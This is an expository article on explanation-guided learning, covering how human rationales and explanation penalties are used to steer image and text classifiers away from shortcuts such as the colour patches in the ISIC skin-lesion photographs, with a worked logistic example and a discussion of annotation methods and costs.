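# Explanation-guided learning: training models on labels, human explanations and explanation regularisers

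## Training a model on reasons as well as answers

In explanation-guided learning, people train a machine-learning model by supplying the right answer for each example and some indication of why it is right. A dermatologist who labels a photograph "malignant" might also outline the lesion, and someone who labels a film review "negative" might underline the sentences that criticise the film. Training penalises the model for wrong answers and, separately, for explanations that disagree with the human ones. Researchers have used the method mostly on image and text classifiers, aiming for models that give explanations people can make sense of and predict better on new data.

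Skin-cancer photographs show why the extra information could matter. In the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) archive, a widely used public collection, many photographs of benign lesions include a coloured elliptical patch for calibrating colour. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, found patches in 8,973 of 19,298 benign images and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones. They trained a standard image network, VGG16, to tell the two classes apart. When they pasted a patch beside malignant lesions in the test photographs, the network's sensitivity (the share of malignant lesions it identifies) fell from 0.886 to 0.191.

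Not all of that drop comes from a learned link between patches and benign lesions. Nauta and colleagues trained a second network on copies of the photographs in which software had painted skin over the patches. This network had essentially no chance to learn that link, yet its sensitivity also fell, from 0.839 to 0.512, when they pasted patches in, perhaps because the patches were unfamiliar. Painting over the patches in benign photographs gives cleaner evidence of the link. It cut the first network's specificity (the share of benign lesions it correctly clears) from 0.999 to 0.788, but the second network's only from 0.999 to 0.993. So the first network did use the patches, but it also used other evidence, since it still cleared nearly four in five of these lesions without them.

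Architectures other than VGG16, an old design, have the same problem. In *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, Penzel and Denzler (2025) trained four architectures on skin images with and without patches, then blended patches into pictures of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. In all four, the patch changed the output far more if the training images had contained patches, about nine times as much for a small convolutional network and thirteen times for a vision transformer. *CAMEO* (2026) lists rulers, ink markings, hair and frame borders as other artefacts, and cites earlier work in which classifiers stayed accurate after researchers had removed the lesion itself. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) reports a similar fault in a model that takes both images and text,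 where the misleading cue is the blue or purple ink that dermatologists use to mark lesions for biopsy.

### Why labels cannot settle the matter

In supervised training, a model makes a prediction for each training example and receives a penalty, called the task loss, that depends on how wrong the prediction was. For classifiers, this loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. For a photograph labelled "benign", the loss is 0.01 if the model gave that label a probability of 99% and 0.51 if it gave it 60%. An optimiser repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to lower the total loss.

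Two networks that output the same probabilities get the same task loss, even if one responds to the border of the lesion and the other to the patch. In the ISIC images, every lesion photographed with a patch is benign, so the patch is excellent evidence there. Training never penalises a network for learning "patch, therefore benign", and the rule lowers its loss on benign lesions that look worrying. The doctor who supplied the label knows that the patch is a piece of equipment, but the label "benign" does not include that knowledge.

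Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, illustrated this difficulty with a toy dataset of five-by-five-pixel images. In one class, the four corner pixels all had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. Either rule alone separates the classes perfectly, so nobody could tell which rule was intended from the labels in this dataset, however many there were. The network learned the corner rule from every random start, but switched to the top-row rule once they added annotations marking the corners as irrelevant.

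A shortcut is a feature, like the patch, that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the intended task. It need not be a visible object. Ross and colleagues cite a model for prioritising pneumonia patients, which learned from hospital records that asthma lowers a patient's risk. Asthma actually makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the patients with asthma had received better care, which improved their recorded outcomes.

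More varied data would help. If the training set included a few hundred malignant lesions photographed beside patches, the patch rule would misclassify them and increase the training loss. But Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, point out that collecting diverse data may be impractical in fields such as healthcare, and they present human explanations as another way to specify a task that the labels don't fully define.

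Whether a shortcut does visible harm depends on the test. An in-distribution test uses held-out data drawn in the same way as the training data. In the ISIC case, this means nearly half of the benign test photographs also have patches, so the shortcut still helps the model. An out-of-distribution test uses data that differ in some respect, such as photographs without patches. Nauta and colleagues' first network had a specificity of 0.750 on the full test set and 0.537 without the photographs that had patches. Heo and colleagues, using a smaller network, got 96.5% accuracy on benign images with a patch and 55.9% on those without one.

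The shortcut does not explain these gaps. The network that Nauta and colleagues trained on painted-over photographs has almost the same gap, with a specificity of 0.999 on benign images with patches and 0.586 on the test set without them. The lesions in photographs with patches seem to be easier to recognise as benign anyway. Comparing two models on test images with and without patches is more informative. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) compared a network with a version that had received human feedback about the patches on 292 training images. The version with feedback was less accurate on test images with patches and more accurate on those without. Someone who looked only at the in-distribution score would have kept the worse model for a clinic without patches.

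### Attributions and rationales

Correcting what a model uses to make predictions requires a way to describe what it uses now. The most common description is an attribution, which scores each input feature by how much it contributed to the prediction. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels gets about 50,000 scores, one per pixel, usually drawn as a heatmap that is brightest where the scores are highest. A sentence from a film review, such as "the romance was enchanting", gets one score per word, perhaps 0.7 for "enchanting", 0.2 for "romance" and close to zero for "the" and "was".

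An explainer is the procedure that computes the attribution. Input gradients measure how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Grad-CAM builds a coarser map from a later layer of an image network. Attention consists of weights that some networks compute themselves to set how much of each word to pass on. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) used Grad-CAM to produce heatmaps that highlight the ISIC patches for an ordinarily trained network.

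Explainers can disagree about the same model, and their measurements of it can be wrong. In one experiment, Ross and colleagues mixed flower measurements into a dataset of tumour measurements. The network's accuracy fell when they removed the flower columns, which showed that it was using them. Input gradients identified those columns, but LIME, a popular explainer that probes a model with altered copies of the input, did not.

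A rationale is the part of an input that a person marks as the reason for the label, such as a radiologist's outline of a suspicious area on a scan or the highlighted phrases in a review. Some projects instead collect a mask over what the model should ignore. Heo and colleagues use such masks, and for the ISIC images the mask covers the patch.

### Plausibility, faithfulness and reliance

Much of the literature asks whether a model's attribution matches a person's rationale. This is easy to check, but the value of a match is less obvious. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two properties that researchers had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and explanation-guided learning usually measures it as the degree of agreement between the attribution and the rationale. Faithfulness, which some papers call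 fidelity, is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model's prediction depends on.

Reliance is what a model's prediction depends on, regardless of what an explainer reports. Researchers measure it by changing or removing parts of the input, as Nauta and colleagues did with their patches.

Suppose a skin-lesion network relies on a patch in the image instead of the lesion. A heatmap that highlights the patch is faithful but implausible. A dermatologist would object to it, and would have learned something true about the network. If the heatmap highlights the lesion, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, and the dermatologist has no reason to object. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that seems sensible but misrepresents how the model reached it. They suggest this may be the worst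 case of all.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation, such as a heatmap, is faithful by inspecting it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Human approval therefore measures only plausibility. They also think it is more productive to ask how faithful an explainer is, for which models and on which inputs, than to seek a yes-or-no verdict, since every explanation simplifies and a determined critic will always find a counterexample.

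This matters more for explanation-guided learning than for explanation in general, because the training rewards a match with the rationale. A network might lower its penalty by ceasing to use the patch, or by shifting its heatmap onto the lesion while still using the patch much as before. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, measured plausibility, faithfulness and reliance separately in networks trained this way, and found that gains in one often came without gains in the others.

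### Two aims and a short history

The idea that reasons could make models more accurate predates neural-network heatmaps. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) asked annotators of film reviews to mark the phrases that justified each verdict. They argued that these rationales would help with credit assignment, which here means working out which of a review's hundreds of words are responsible for its label. A learner normally needs many examples to do this, but a rationale narrows the search, so the learner should need less data. This argument applies even when the dataset has no defects or shortcuts. With 1,600 training reviews, rationales raised the accuracy of a linear classifier from 88.5% to 92.2%.

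Ross and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks a decade later by penalising the network's attributions, and popularised the phrase "right for the right reasons". They use it for a model whose learned rules generalise well and agree with what experts know about the problem. This definition combines interpretability with accuracy, and their paper gives the usual argument for expecting the first to improve the second. If explanations faithfully describe how a model behaves, forcing them to match expert knowledge should bring the behaviour closer to that knowledge. A model that relies on what experts rely on should then stay more accurate when a shortcut disappears.

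The argument is sound only if the explainer is faithful to the model. Otherwise, training can change the explanation without changing the model's behaviour. The argument also assumes that the human rationale marks evidence which is both correct and sufficient for the task. Rieger and colleagues warn that wrong or biased explanations will produce a wrong and biased model, just as wrong labels would. Even when training works as intended, a model that stops using a shortcut may lose accuracy on any test where the shortcut still holds. Given these limits, mixed results are unsurprising, and *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) describes the findings of earlier studies on language tasks as heterogeneous.

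By the early 2020s, groups working on images, text and visual question answering had developed many variants of explanation-guided learning, largely independently. *Going Beyond XAI* (Gao, Gu and colleagues, 2022), a survey published in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2024, brought them together under a common objective that combines a task loss, an explanation loss that penalises disagreement with the human rationale, and an explanation regulariser that encourages a general property such as sparsity.

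The survey calls the field explanation-guided learning, but older names are still in use. Gao and colleagues list explanation supervision, attention supervision, explanation alignment and learning from explanation, and Heo and colleagues write "machine learning from explanations", or MLX. Ross and colleagues use "explanation regularization" for a penalty based on human annotations, whereas in the survey's objective it means the term that needs no such annotations. Explanation-based learning is an older and different method. A program uses a formal theory of its domain, such as the rules of chess, to deduce why a single example is an instance of a concept, and then generalises from the deduction.

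### The order of the work

A project in explanation-guided learning begins with the objective, which sets what the model is penalised for and how the separate penalties are combined. Annotators then produce rationales, which need checking because annotators overlook things and disagree with one another. An optimiser cannot use a highlighted phrase or a hand-drawn outline directly, so the rationales must be turned into a training signal, either by penalising the model's attributions or by altering its training inputs. Explanation regularisers can supplement human annotations or be used where there are none.

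The next decisions are how to weight the different penalties and which trained model to choose. Choosing a model is difficult when the validation data contain the same shortcut as the training data. Testing covers whether predictions have improved, both in and out of distribution, and whether the model now relies on different evidence. Language models that write explanations in sentences need separate treatment because the explanation is part of the model's output, and training can change its wording directly.

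## The three-term objective and a worked example

The general objective in the survey by Gao and colleagues adds two penalties to the ordinary task loss. Training searches for the model parameters that minimise

task loss(f(X), Y) + α × explanation loss(g(f, X, Y), M) + β × regulariser(g(f, X, Y))

Here f is the model. X holds the training inputs, with one row for each of N examples and one column for each of D features, and Y holds the labels. The explainer g takes the model, the inputs and the labels and returns an attribution for every feature. M is the human annotation, usually a table of the same shape as X, showing which features a person marked as relevant (or, in some projects, as irrelevant). The developer chooses α and β before training to set the weight of each penalty relative to the task loss. If both are zero, training is ordinary supervised learning.

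The task loss trains the model to give the right answers without specifying which evidence to use. The explanation loss adds that information but little else. A dermatologist's outline marks where the evidence is but doesn't indicate whether the lesion is cancerous. A network that ignored the photograph and gave every lesion a 50% chance of being benign would have zero input gradients everywhere, so it would perfectly satisfy a penalty on gradients outside the lesion. When Ross and colleagues set the weight on their explanation loss too high, their model did no better than random guessing.

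The regulariser can encourage sparsity, so that a few features get most of the attribution, but it can't determine which features those are. A network that relied only on the patch might well have a sparser heatmap than one that used the lesion's colour, border and texture.

Many published methods use only part of this objective. Rieger and colleagues use a task loss and an explanation loss, with no third term. Ross and colleagues include a third term, but it penalises large parameters rather than explanations.

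"Explanation regularisation" can refer to a penalty that uses human annotations or one that doesn't, and the two are closely related. In statistics, a regulariser is anything added to the task loss to narrow down the acceptable solutions, so the explanation loss, which uses annotations, is one too, and some papers on language models also call it explanation regularisation. The formula that Ross and colleagues use covers both cases. It multiplies each input gradient by an entry in a mask, 1 for "irrelevant" and 0 otherwise, and penalises the square of the result. If a person fills in the mask, this is an explanation loss. If every entry is 1, it penalises all input gradients, needs no annotator, and counts as an explanation regulariser in the survey's sense. Readers can tell which meaning a paper uses by whether the penalty required human annotations.

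### Why the explainer must be differentiable

Neural network optimisers use derivatives, which measure how the total loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. At each step, they move every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Computing the derivatives of the explanation loss requires differentiating through g. If g gave a 1 to the brightest tenth of the pixels and a 0 to the rest, a tiny change to a parameter would usually leave that map unchanged, so the derivative would be zero and the explanation loss would give the optimiser no direction to follow.

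Some explainers are also too slow for training. Ross and colleagues timed two of them on a laptop, using small images of handwritten digits. LIME, which uses many altered copies of each input, took 1.54 seconds per explanation, while input gradients took 0.000045 seconds. At LIME's speed, explaining 60,000 images once would take more than a day, and training needs new explanations every time the model changes.

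Input gradients take little compute to calculate, but training on them takes more. An input gradient is already a derivative, so lowering a penalty on it requires second derivatives, which measure how the gradient changes with each parameter. Ordinary backpropagation computes derivatives by working backwards through a network's layers. The usual way to get the second derivatives is double backpropagation, which Finlay and Oberman (2019) describe in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* as one pass to find the gradient with respect to the input and another to differentiate the penalty on that gradient with respect to the parameters.

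Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, treats this as ordinary backpropagation through a network twice as deep and counts the compute-intensive layer operations. An ordinary training step for a network with L layers takes 2L − 1 of them. A step that penalises the gradient of the task loss takes 4L − 1, because it can reuse some intermediate results, and a step that penalises some other gradient generally takes 5L − 2. For a 16-layer network, that is 31 operations without a penalty and 63 or 78 with one, or roughly two to two and a half times as many.

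A penalty on input gradients can be used to train networks built from ReLUs, a very common component that outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged. The logit of such a network (its raw score for a class, before conversion to a probability) is piecewise linear in the input, so its second derivative with respect to the input is zero almost everywhere. But the optimiser uses a different second derivative, which measures how the input gradient changes with the parameters. This is generally not zero, because the input gradient within each linear piece depends on the network's weights. Etmann shows that the penalty can jump where an input crosses from one piece to another, although averaging over a batch of examples smooths out much of this.

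Rieger and colleagues write that even the simplest gradient-based penalties more than double the memory needed for a given batch. On the skin-lesion images, they had to cut the batch size to 16 to run the method of Ross and colleagues. Nagano, Fujii and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance*, measured a smaller increase. They trained VGG16 on composite bird photographs and penalised the gradient of each class's logit in regions that came from a different photograph. With 32 images per batch, memory rose from 10 to 14 gigabytes and the time for one pass through the data rose from 140 to 150 seconds. That time presumably includes loading and preparing the images, which the penalty doesn't affect, so it may understate the extra computation. Their method also needed only 15 passes instead of 50, which cut the total training time from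 1.9 hours to 0.6.

Several methods avoid the second derivatives. The network computes attention weights in its forward pass, so a penalty on them needs only first derivatives. Rieger and colleagues use an explainer called contextual decomposition, which also runs during the forward pass and splits the output into the part due to a chosen group of features and the remainder. Finlay and Oberman replace double backpropagation with a finite difference, moving the input a small step along its gradient and measuring the change in loss. They found this about 50% faster on networks for small colour photographs and 10% faster on networks for handwritten digits.

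Grad-CAM needs a different shortcut. It builds a heatmap by adding up a layer's feature maps, each multiplied by a weight, and those weights are gradients. *Learning from the Right Regions* (2026), a study of medical image classifiers, treats the weights as constants when training three of its transformer models. This removes the second derivatives, but the training gradient then omits the effect that parameter changes have on the heatmap through the weights.

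Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over 20 to 300 points between a reference input and the real one, is among the explainers that take the most computation. In *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) cite earlier work in which training with it took up to 30 times as long as standard training. Their alternative, expected gradients, draws points at random and builds up the average over many training steps, so it needs only one additional gradient calculation per step. They also dispute the claim by Rieger and colleagues that contextual decomposition is much faster than expected gradients. They attribute the reported gap to errors in Rieger and colleagues' re-implementation of expected gradients, and say that their method often trains faster.

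### One explanation per example, or one for the whole model

Most explanation-guided learning uses local guidance, in which every annotated example has its own explanation. A patch may be at the top left of one photograph and the bottom right of the next, so each photograph has its own mask. Examples without annotations add nothing to the explanation loss. On their toy images, Ross and colleagues needed about 1,000 annotated examples, 5% of the dataset, to switch the network from one rule to the other, but only 50 when they put some in every training batch.

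Global guidance uses one explanation for the model as a whole. The most direct way to get one is to average the attributions over the dataset:

global attribution = (1/N) × Σ g(f, Xᵢ, Yᵢ), summing over the examples i = 1 to N

The explanation loss then compares this single list of D scores with a single human list m. Other methods train a simple stand-in for the model, such as a set of if-then rules, and let people edit it.

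A global annotation takes far less work, since somebody writes it only once. It suits data in which a feature has the same meaning everywhere, such as a hospital table with a column for the patient's record number, or a text classifier in which certain words should never affect the prediction. It is poorly suited to the lesion photographs, because no pixel position always contains the patch. Ross and colleagues object more broadly that many features matter only in the context of particular examples, so a single list of important features may not exist.

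Gao and colleagues point out that an average attribution depends on which examples go into it. Positive and negative attributions can also cancel. If a feature has an attribution of +1 on half the examples and −1 on the other half, its average is zero even though the model uses it on every example. Erion and colleagues avoid this cancellation in their penalties on dataset-wide importance by averaging absolute values.

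### A worked example

Suppose a logistic model estimates the probability that a lesion is benign (label 1). Feature 1 is real evidence, such as a regular border, and feature 2 is a shortcut, the presence of a patch. The weights are w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 1.5, with no constant term. The only training example is a benign lesion with both features, so the input is (1, 1).

The logit is 0.5 × 1 + 1.5 × 1 = 2. The logistic function turns this into a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.881, and the task loss is −ln(0.881) = 0.127.

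The explanation is the gradient of the logit with respect to the input. Because the logit is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, this gradient is the pair of weights, (0.5, 1.5), and three-quarters of the attribution is on the patch, feature 2. An annotator has marked this feature as irrelevant, so the explanation loss is the square of its attribution, 1.5² = 2.25. With α = 0.1, it adds 0.225 to the total. The regulariser is the sum of the absolute attributions, 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, and with β = 0.05 it adds 0.100. Together with the label loss, the total is 0.452.

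The optimiser takes one step of gradient descent at a learning rate of 1, so it subtracts from each weight the derivative of the total loss with respect to that weight. The task loss has a derivative of (0.881 − 1) × 1 = −0.119 for both weights. The explanation loss has a derivative of 2 × 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.300 for w₂ and zero for w₁, and the regulariser has a derivative of 0.050 for each. The table gives the resulting changes, which have the opposite signs because the step subtracts the derivatives.

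| Term | Before the step | Change to w₁ | Change to w₂ | After the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss | 0.127 | +0.119 | +0.119 | 0.148 |
| Explanation loss × α | 0.225 | 0 | −0.300 | 0.161 |
| Regulariser × β | 0.100 | −0.050 | −0.050 | 0.092 |
| Total | 0.452 | +0.069 | −0.231 | 0.401 |

The new weights are w₁ = 0.569 and w₂ = 1.269.

The task loss pushes both weights up by the same amount, because the border and the patch are both present and the label is "benign". The regulariser pushes both down equally. Only the explanation loss treats the two features differently, so without the annotation w₂ would stay exactly 1 above w₁ however many steps the optimiser took on this example.

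The trade-off appears at the first step. The total loss falls from 0.452 to 0.401, but the task loss, the usual measure of fit, rises from 0.127 to 0.148. Training on the task loss alone would have lowered it to 0.101.

The guided step improves the model's prediction for a case outside the training data, a malignant lesion with a patch and an irregular border, whose input is (0, 1). The original model gives this lesion an 82% chance of being benign. One step on the task loss alone would raise that to 83%, while the guided step lowers it to 78%.

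In this example, guidance raises the task loss only temporarily. If the optimiser continues with the same settings, the task loss peaks at 0.163 after three steps, drops below its starting value on the twelfth and eventually settles at 0.051, with w₁ near 2.94 and w₂ at zero. The model then relies on the border instead of the patch. If w₁ were stuck at 0.5, perhaps because the real evidence was hard to extract from the image, w₂ would settle near 0.81 and the task loss at 0.239, almost double its starting value. So whether guidance permanently raises the task loss on the training data depends largely on whether the model can get enough from the real evidence to replace the shortcut.

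*Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) warns that the gradients of the two losses may point in different directions and nearly cancel, which can leave a network stuck in a bad local optimum. Training can't get stuck this way in the logistic example, because its total loss has only one minimum, but a deep network has no such guarantee. In *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026), however, the task loss and the explanation loss fell together over training, and validation accuracy stayed comparable to that of a model trained on the task loss alone. These findings are compatible because losses that conflict over one weight at one step can both fall over a whole run.

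The example is easy mainly because the model is linear and the explanation is the gradient of its logit. The patch's attribution is then the weight w₂, which is also how much the logit drops when the patch disappears. The optimiser therefore can't lower the attribution without lowering the model's reliance on the patch by the same amount.

Even a small change to the explainer breaks this link. If the explanation were the gradient of the probability instead of the logit, the patch's attribution would be p(1 − p)w₂, where p is the predicted probability. The factor p(1 − p) shrinks as the model becomes more confident. One step on the task loss alone raises w₂ from 1.5 to 1.619, so the model relies more on the patch, but it lowers the patch's attribution from 0.157 to 0.141.

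In a deep network, even the gradient of the logit describes the model only very close to one input. Erion and colleagues note that the gradient can be zero for an important feature if the network's response has levelled off there. Lowering a feature's attribution therefore doesn't guarantee that the network relies on it less.

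## Collecting and checking human explanations

Every explanation loss compares the model's attributions with an annotation, M, that somebody has to produce. Whoever pays for the annotations must first choose their form, which affects both the cost and what the model can learn. For example, a dermatologist can trace the edge of a lesion pixel by pixel or drag a rectangle around it. The rectangle is quicker to draw, but it also includes healthy skin and perhaps part of a patch.

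The table gives the usual forms and some public datasets that contain them, mostly from a list in the survey by Gao and colleagues.

| Form | What it leaves out | Public datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation mask | Which parts of the object matter, and how much | Gender Classification, Scene Recognition, Face Glasses Recognition |
| Bounding box | Where the object ends and the background begins | Caltech-UCSD Birds, RSNA Pneumonia Detection, PASCAL VOC |
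| Highlighted words or phrases | How those words depend on their context | e-SNLI, BoolQ, Movie Reviews, HateXplain |
| Highlighted sentences | Which words in the sentence matter | FEVER, MultiRC, Evidence Inference |
| List of features or parts | How the listed features interact | BBBP, BACE, TOX21 (atoms and bonds in molecules) |
| One list for the whole task | Anything that varies between examples | Usually written for the task |

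Most of the text datasets belong to ERASER, a benchmark of seven datasets. One of these, e-SNLI, has about 549,000 training examples. Each is a pair of sentences labelled by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The decisive words are highlighted, and the dataset also includes explanations written in full sentences. HateXplain, which is separate from ERASER, has about 15,000 training posts labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. The image datasets are much smaller. Gender Classification and Scene Recognition each have around 2,000 annotated photographs, and the survey's experiments use only 100 of them for training.

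*Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) reports that bounding boxes are much cheaper than segmentation masks. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (Tao and Shokri) quotes Amazon's prices for crowd workers as 1.2 cents to label an image and 3.6 cents to draw a box. A radiologist would charge far more for either task.

Sometimes the annotations already exist. The Face Glasses set reuses outlines of eyes and glasses drawn for another purpose in an earlier project. In GQA, a set of questions about pictures, software generates each question from a description of the scene, so the relevant objects are already known. Researchers can also record what people do instead of asking them for reasons. For VQA-HAT, they showed people blurred pictures and had them sharpen the regions they needed to answer a question.

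For tables of data, an annotator can tick the columns that matter or choose a reason from a fixed set. A single list can also cover the whole task. Gao and colleagues cite a classifier of toxic comments whose developers set one target attribution for each word in the vocabulary.

### Marking what matters and marking what to ignore

An annotator can mark the evidence the model should use (a positive mask) or the features it should ignore (a negative mask). Mistakes in the two kinds of mask have different effects, because many explanation losses treat everything outside a positive mask as irrelevant.

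Gao, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *RES*, describe a photograph labelled "wild nature" in which the annotator circled some wildflowers but missed one. People tend to stop once they have marked enough to convince someone else. Suppose the photograph has three flowers, the model gives each an attribution of 0.6, and the loss is the squared attribution outside the mask. The missed flower then adds 0.36 to the loss, as much as a shortcut with the same attribution would. Training therefore pushes the model to stop using the missed flower, even though it is good evidence for the label.

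An incomplete negative mask does less damage. If an annotator marks the coloured patch on a skin photograph but overlooks a ruler, the model can still use the ruler, as it could have without any annotation. But annotators can only mark shortcuts they know about. Tao and Shokri argue that it is much easier to give the right reason than to list every way a model might go wrong, and that developers who know of a shortcut would do better to remove it from the training data. Removal is practical for a patch that software can paint over, but less so for a colour cast that affects the whole photograph.

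### Noisy marks and disagreement

The RES method tries to make training tolerate imperfect masks. Gao and colleagues start from three problems: annotators draw boundaries inaccurately, they miss whole regions, and their masks are all-or-nothing while a model's attributions are continuous. Annotators provide two masks per image: F, which is 1 on pixels marked as relevant, and C, which is 1 on pixels marked as irrelevant. The target H = F − C is therefore +1, −1 or, on unmarked pixels, 0. If A is the model's attribution map, the explanation loss for one image is

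max{0, ‖(B − H) · K‖ − s} + d(A · K, h(F, C) · K)

K is 1 on every pixel that the annotator marked either way and 0 elsewhere, so multiplying by it removes unmarked pixels from both terms, and the missed wildflower adds no penalty.

The first term makes a coarse comparison using B, a two-valued version of the attribution map A that is +1 where A reaches a threshold and −1 below it. The method picks the threshold that makes B agree with as many marked pixels as possible. The slack, s, is the amount of disagreement allowed without penalty. (Gao and colleagues call it α, the letter used above for the weight on the explanation loss.) Training replaces the hard threshold with a smooth S-shaped curve to keep the loss differentiable.

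The second term compares more finely, using a distance d between the attributions and a smoothed mask, h(F, C). Smoothing gives pixels near a hand-drawn edge intermediate values, so a slightly misplaced line matters less. Of the method's two versions, RES-G uses a fixed blur and RES-L learns the smoothing during training.

Because the RES loss ignores unmarked pixels, it does not discourage the model from using a shortcut elsewhere in the image if annotators mark only relevant regions. RES therefore depends on annotators marking some irrelevant regions too.

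Gao and colleagues trained an image network on 100 annotated photographs for each of two tasks. The network told men from women with 68.4% accuracy without explanations (the baseline), 71.3% with RES-G and 70.4% with RES-L. GRADIA and HAICS, two earlier methods that use the raw masks, reached 70.0% and 69.3%. For telling natural scenes from urban ones, accuracy was 93.4% at baseline, 95.9% with RES-G and about 95% with the earlier methods. The differences are small, and GRADIA's accuracy in the first task varied by about 1.5 points between runs. RES had a clearer advantage with only 10 or 20 training images, when it still beat the baseline but the earlier methods fell below it. The slack can't explain all of RES's advantage, because RES-L also beat the baseline with the slack set to zero.

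When several people annotate the same example, developers can keep every word that anyone marked (the union) or only the words that everyone marked (the intersection). In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens tried both on HateXplain, training four language models with and without the rationales. For one model, ModernBERT, rationales improved F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms, by 22% with the union and 14% with the intersection. The gain was also larger with the union for two of the other three models, and Kamp and colleagues conclude that disputed words are worth including.

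The union's larger percentage gains come from lower baseline scores. ModernBERT's baseline, which doesn't use rationales, scored 0.499 in the union experiment and 0.547 in the intersection experiment, although the posts and labels were the same. Applying the percentage gains gives final scores of about 0.61 for the union and 0.62 for the intersection. Pythia's final scores are about 0.62 and 0.64, and for each of the remaining two models the scores are practically equal. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer either rule.

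Developers can also model the annotators. *MAGI* (2023) describes a system for medical images that learns from several people's noisy annotations and infers who made each one.

Errors can also arise when accurate marks are converted into a form the model can use. In visual question answering, many models receive a list of objects found by a detector instead of raw pixels, so software must match each marked region to objects on the list, usually by checking how much they overlap. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, found that overlap alone selected an average of 5.4 objects per training question, compared with 2.6 when the object's name and attributes also had to match. Only 30% of the training questions came with all the evidence needed to answer them, because the detector had missed or misidentified something in the rest.

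They then added the missing evidence to the training inputs and tested models on questions with a different distribution of answers. They kept only the questions for which the detector had found everything relevant. Without explanation guidance, accuracy was 62.5%. A guidance method called VisFIS raised it to 66.4% with marks matched by overlap and 68.8% with marks that also matched in content. With the uncorrected training inputs, VisFIS had added less than two points. The experiment suggests that some disappointing results are due to bad targets, but the corrections required detailed descriptions of every scene, which few datasets have. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) also reports that annotation quality matters more than quantity.

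In some fields, the target explanation can come from theory instead of opinion. Dembinsky and colleagues describe work by Talies and colleagues on networks that locate the tip of a crack in a material, where the target is derived from the stress field around the tip. This gives a continuous value at every point, so no one has to smooth hand-drawn edges or resolve disagreements between annotators. The approach requires a physical theory of what the image shows, which dermatologists don't have for melanoma.

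### How many annotations are needed

Several studies have got results from annotating a small part of the training data. Rao and colleagues used PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, and measured the share of positive attribution that fell inside bounding boxes around objects. With boxes on 1% of the training images (25 photographs), this share rose by up to 23 percentage points, and with boxes on 10%, the results were close to those from annotating every image. However, this share measures plausibility, and F1 fell by 0.3 points.

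They also tested whether a few boxes could correct a shortcut, using Waterbirds-100, a synthetic dataset. In its training pictures, waterbirds always appear on water and landbirds on land, but in the test pictures either kind of bird is equally likely to appear on either background. With boxes on 1% of the training images, accuracy on the hardest group, waterbirds on land, rose from 43.4% to 56.1%, which is still not much better than the 50% expected from guessing between two classes.

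The boxes don't need to be precise if the loss is suitable. Rao and colleagues enlarged them by up to 50% and compared two losses. Their "Energy" loss rewards the model for putting a larger share of its attribution anywhere inside the box, and enlarging the boxes barely affected its results. The L1 loss pushes the model to spread attribution evenly over the whole box, including the background, and its results became markedly worse.

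Results from other kinds of data are similar. *Taking a HINT* reports that a model trained with human attention maps for 6% of the training data beat the leading methods on question-answering tests designed to penalise guessing from the question's wording. *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* (2020) used tables of data with a reason attached to each record. When only 10% of the records kept their reasons and a classifier filled in the rest, most of the algorithms tested lost only a little accuracy. The reasons in these datasets may follow simple logical rules, which would make them unusually easy to fill in.

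A small number of explanations might help more if they cover the examples that a model finds hardest to learn from. Tao and Shokri trained networks on datasets in which one class made up 10% of the images, and explained only the images in that class. They alternated between training on labels and training on explanations instead of adding the losses. One task was to tell whether a triangle points up or down. With 50 training images, they explained five. To check whether the networks had learned the intended rule, they tested the networks on pentagons cut from the middle of triangles. Accuracy was 57.3% with labels alone, 61.8% with five images explained and 79.9% with all 50 explained.

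Here, explaining only the minority class gave about a fifth of the gain from explaining everything. It gave most of the gain in a second task, telling cartoon foxes with triangular heads from cats with round ones. With 100 training images, accuracy at telling plain triangles from circles was 57.3% with labels alone, 64.2% with the minority class explained and 65.7% with everything explained. With 1,000 training images, neither set of explanations helped.

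The money spent on explanations could also buy more labels. At the prices Tao and Shokri quote, an image with a label and a box costs 4.8 cents, four times as much as a label alone. They report that explanations cut the number of images needed by a factor of at least three, and conclude that buying explanations is more cost-efficient. At these prices, however, explanations save money only if they cut the number of images by a factor of more than four.

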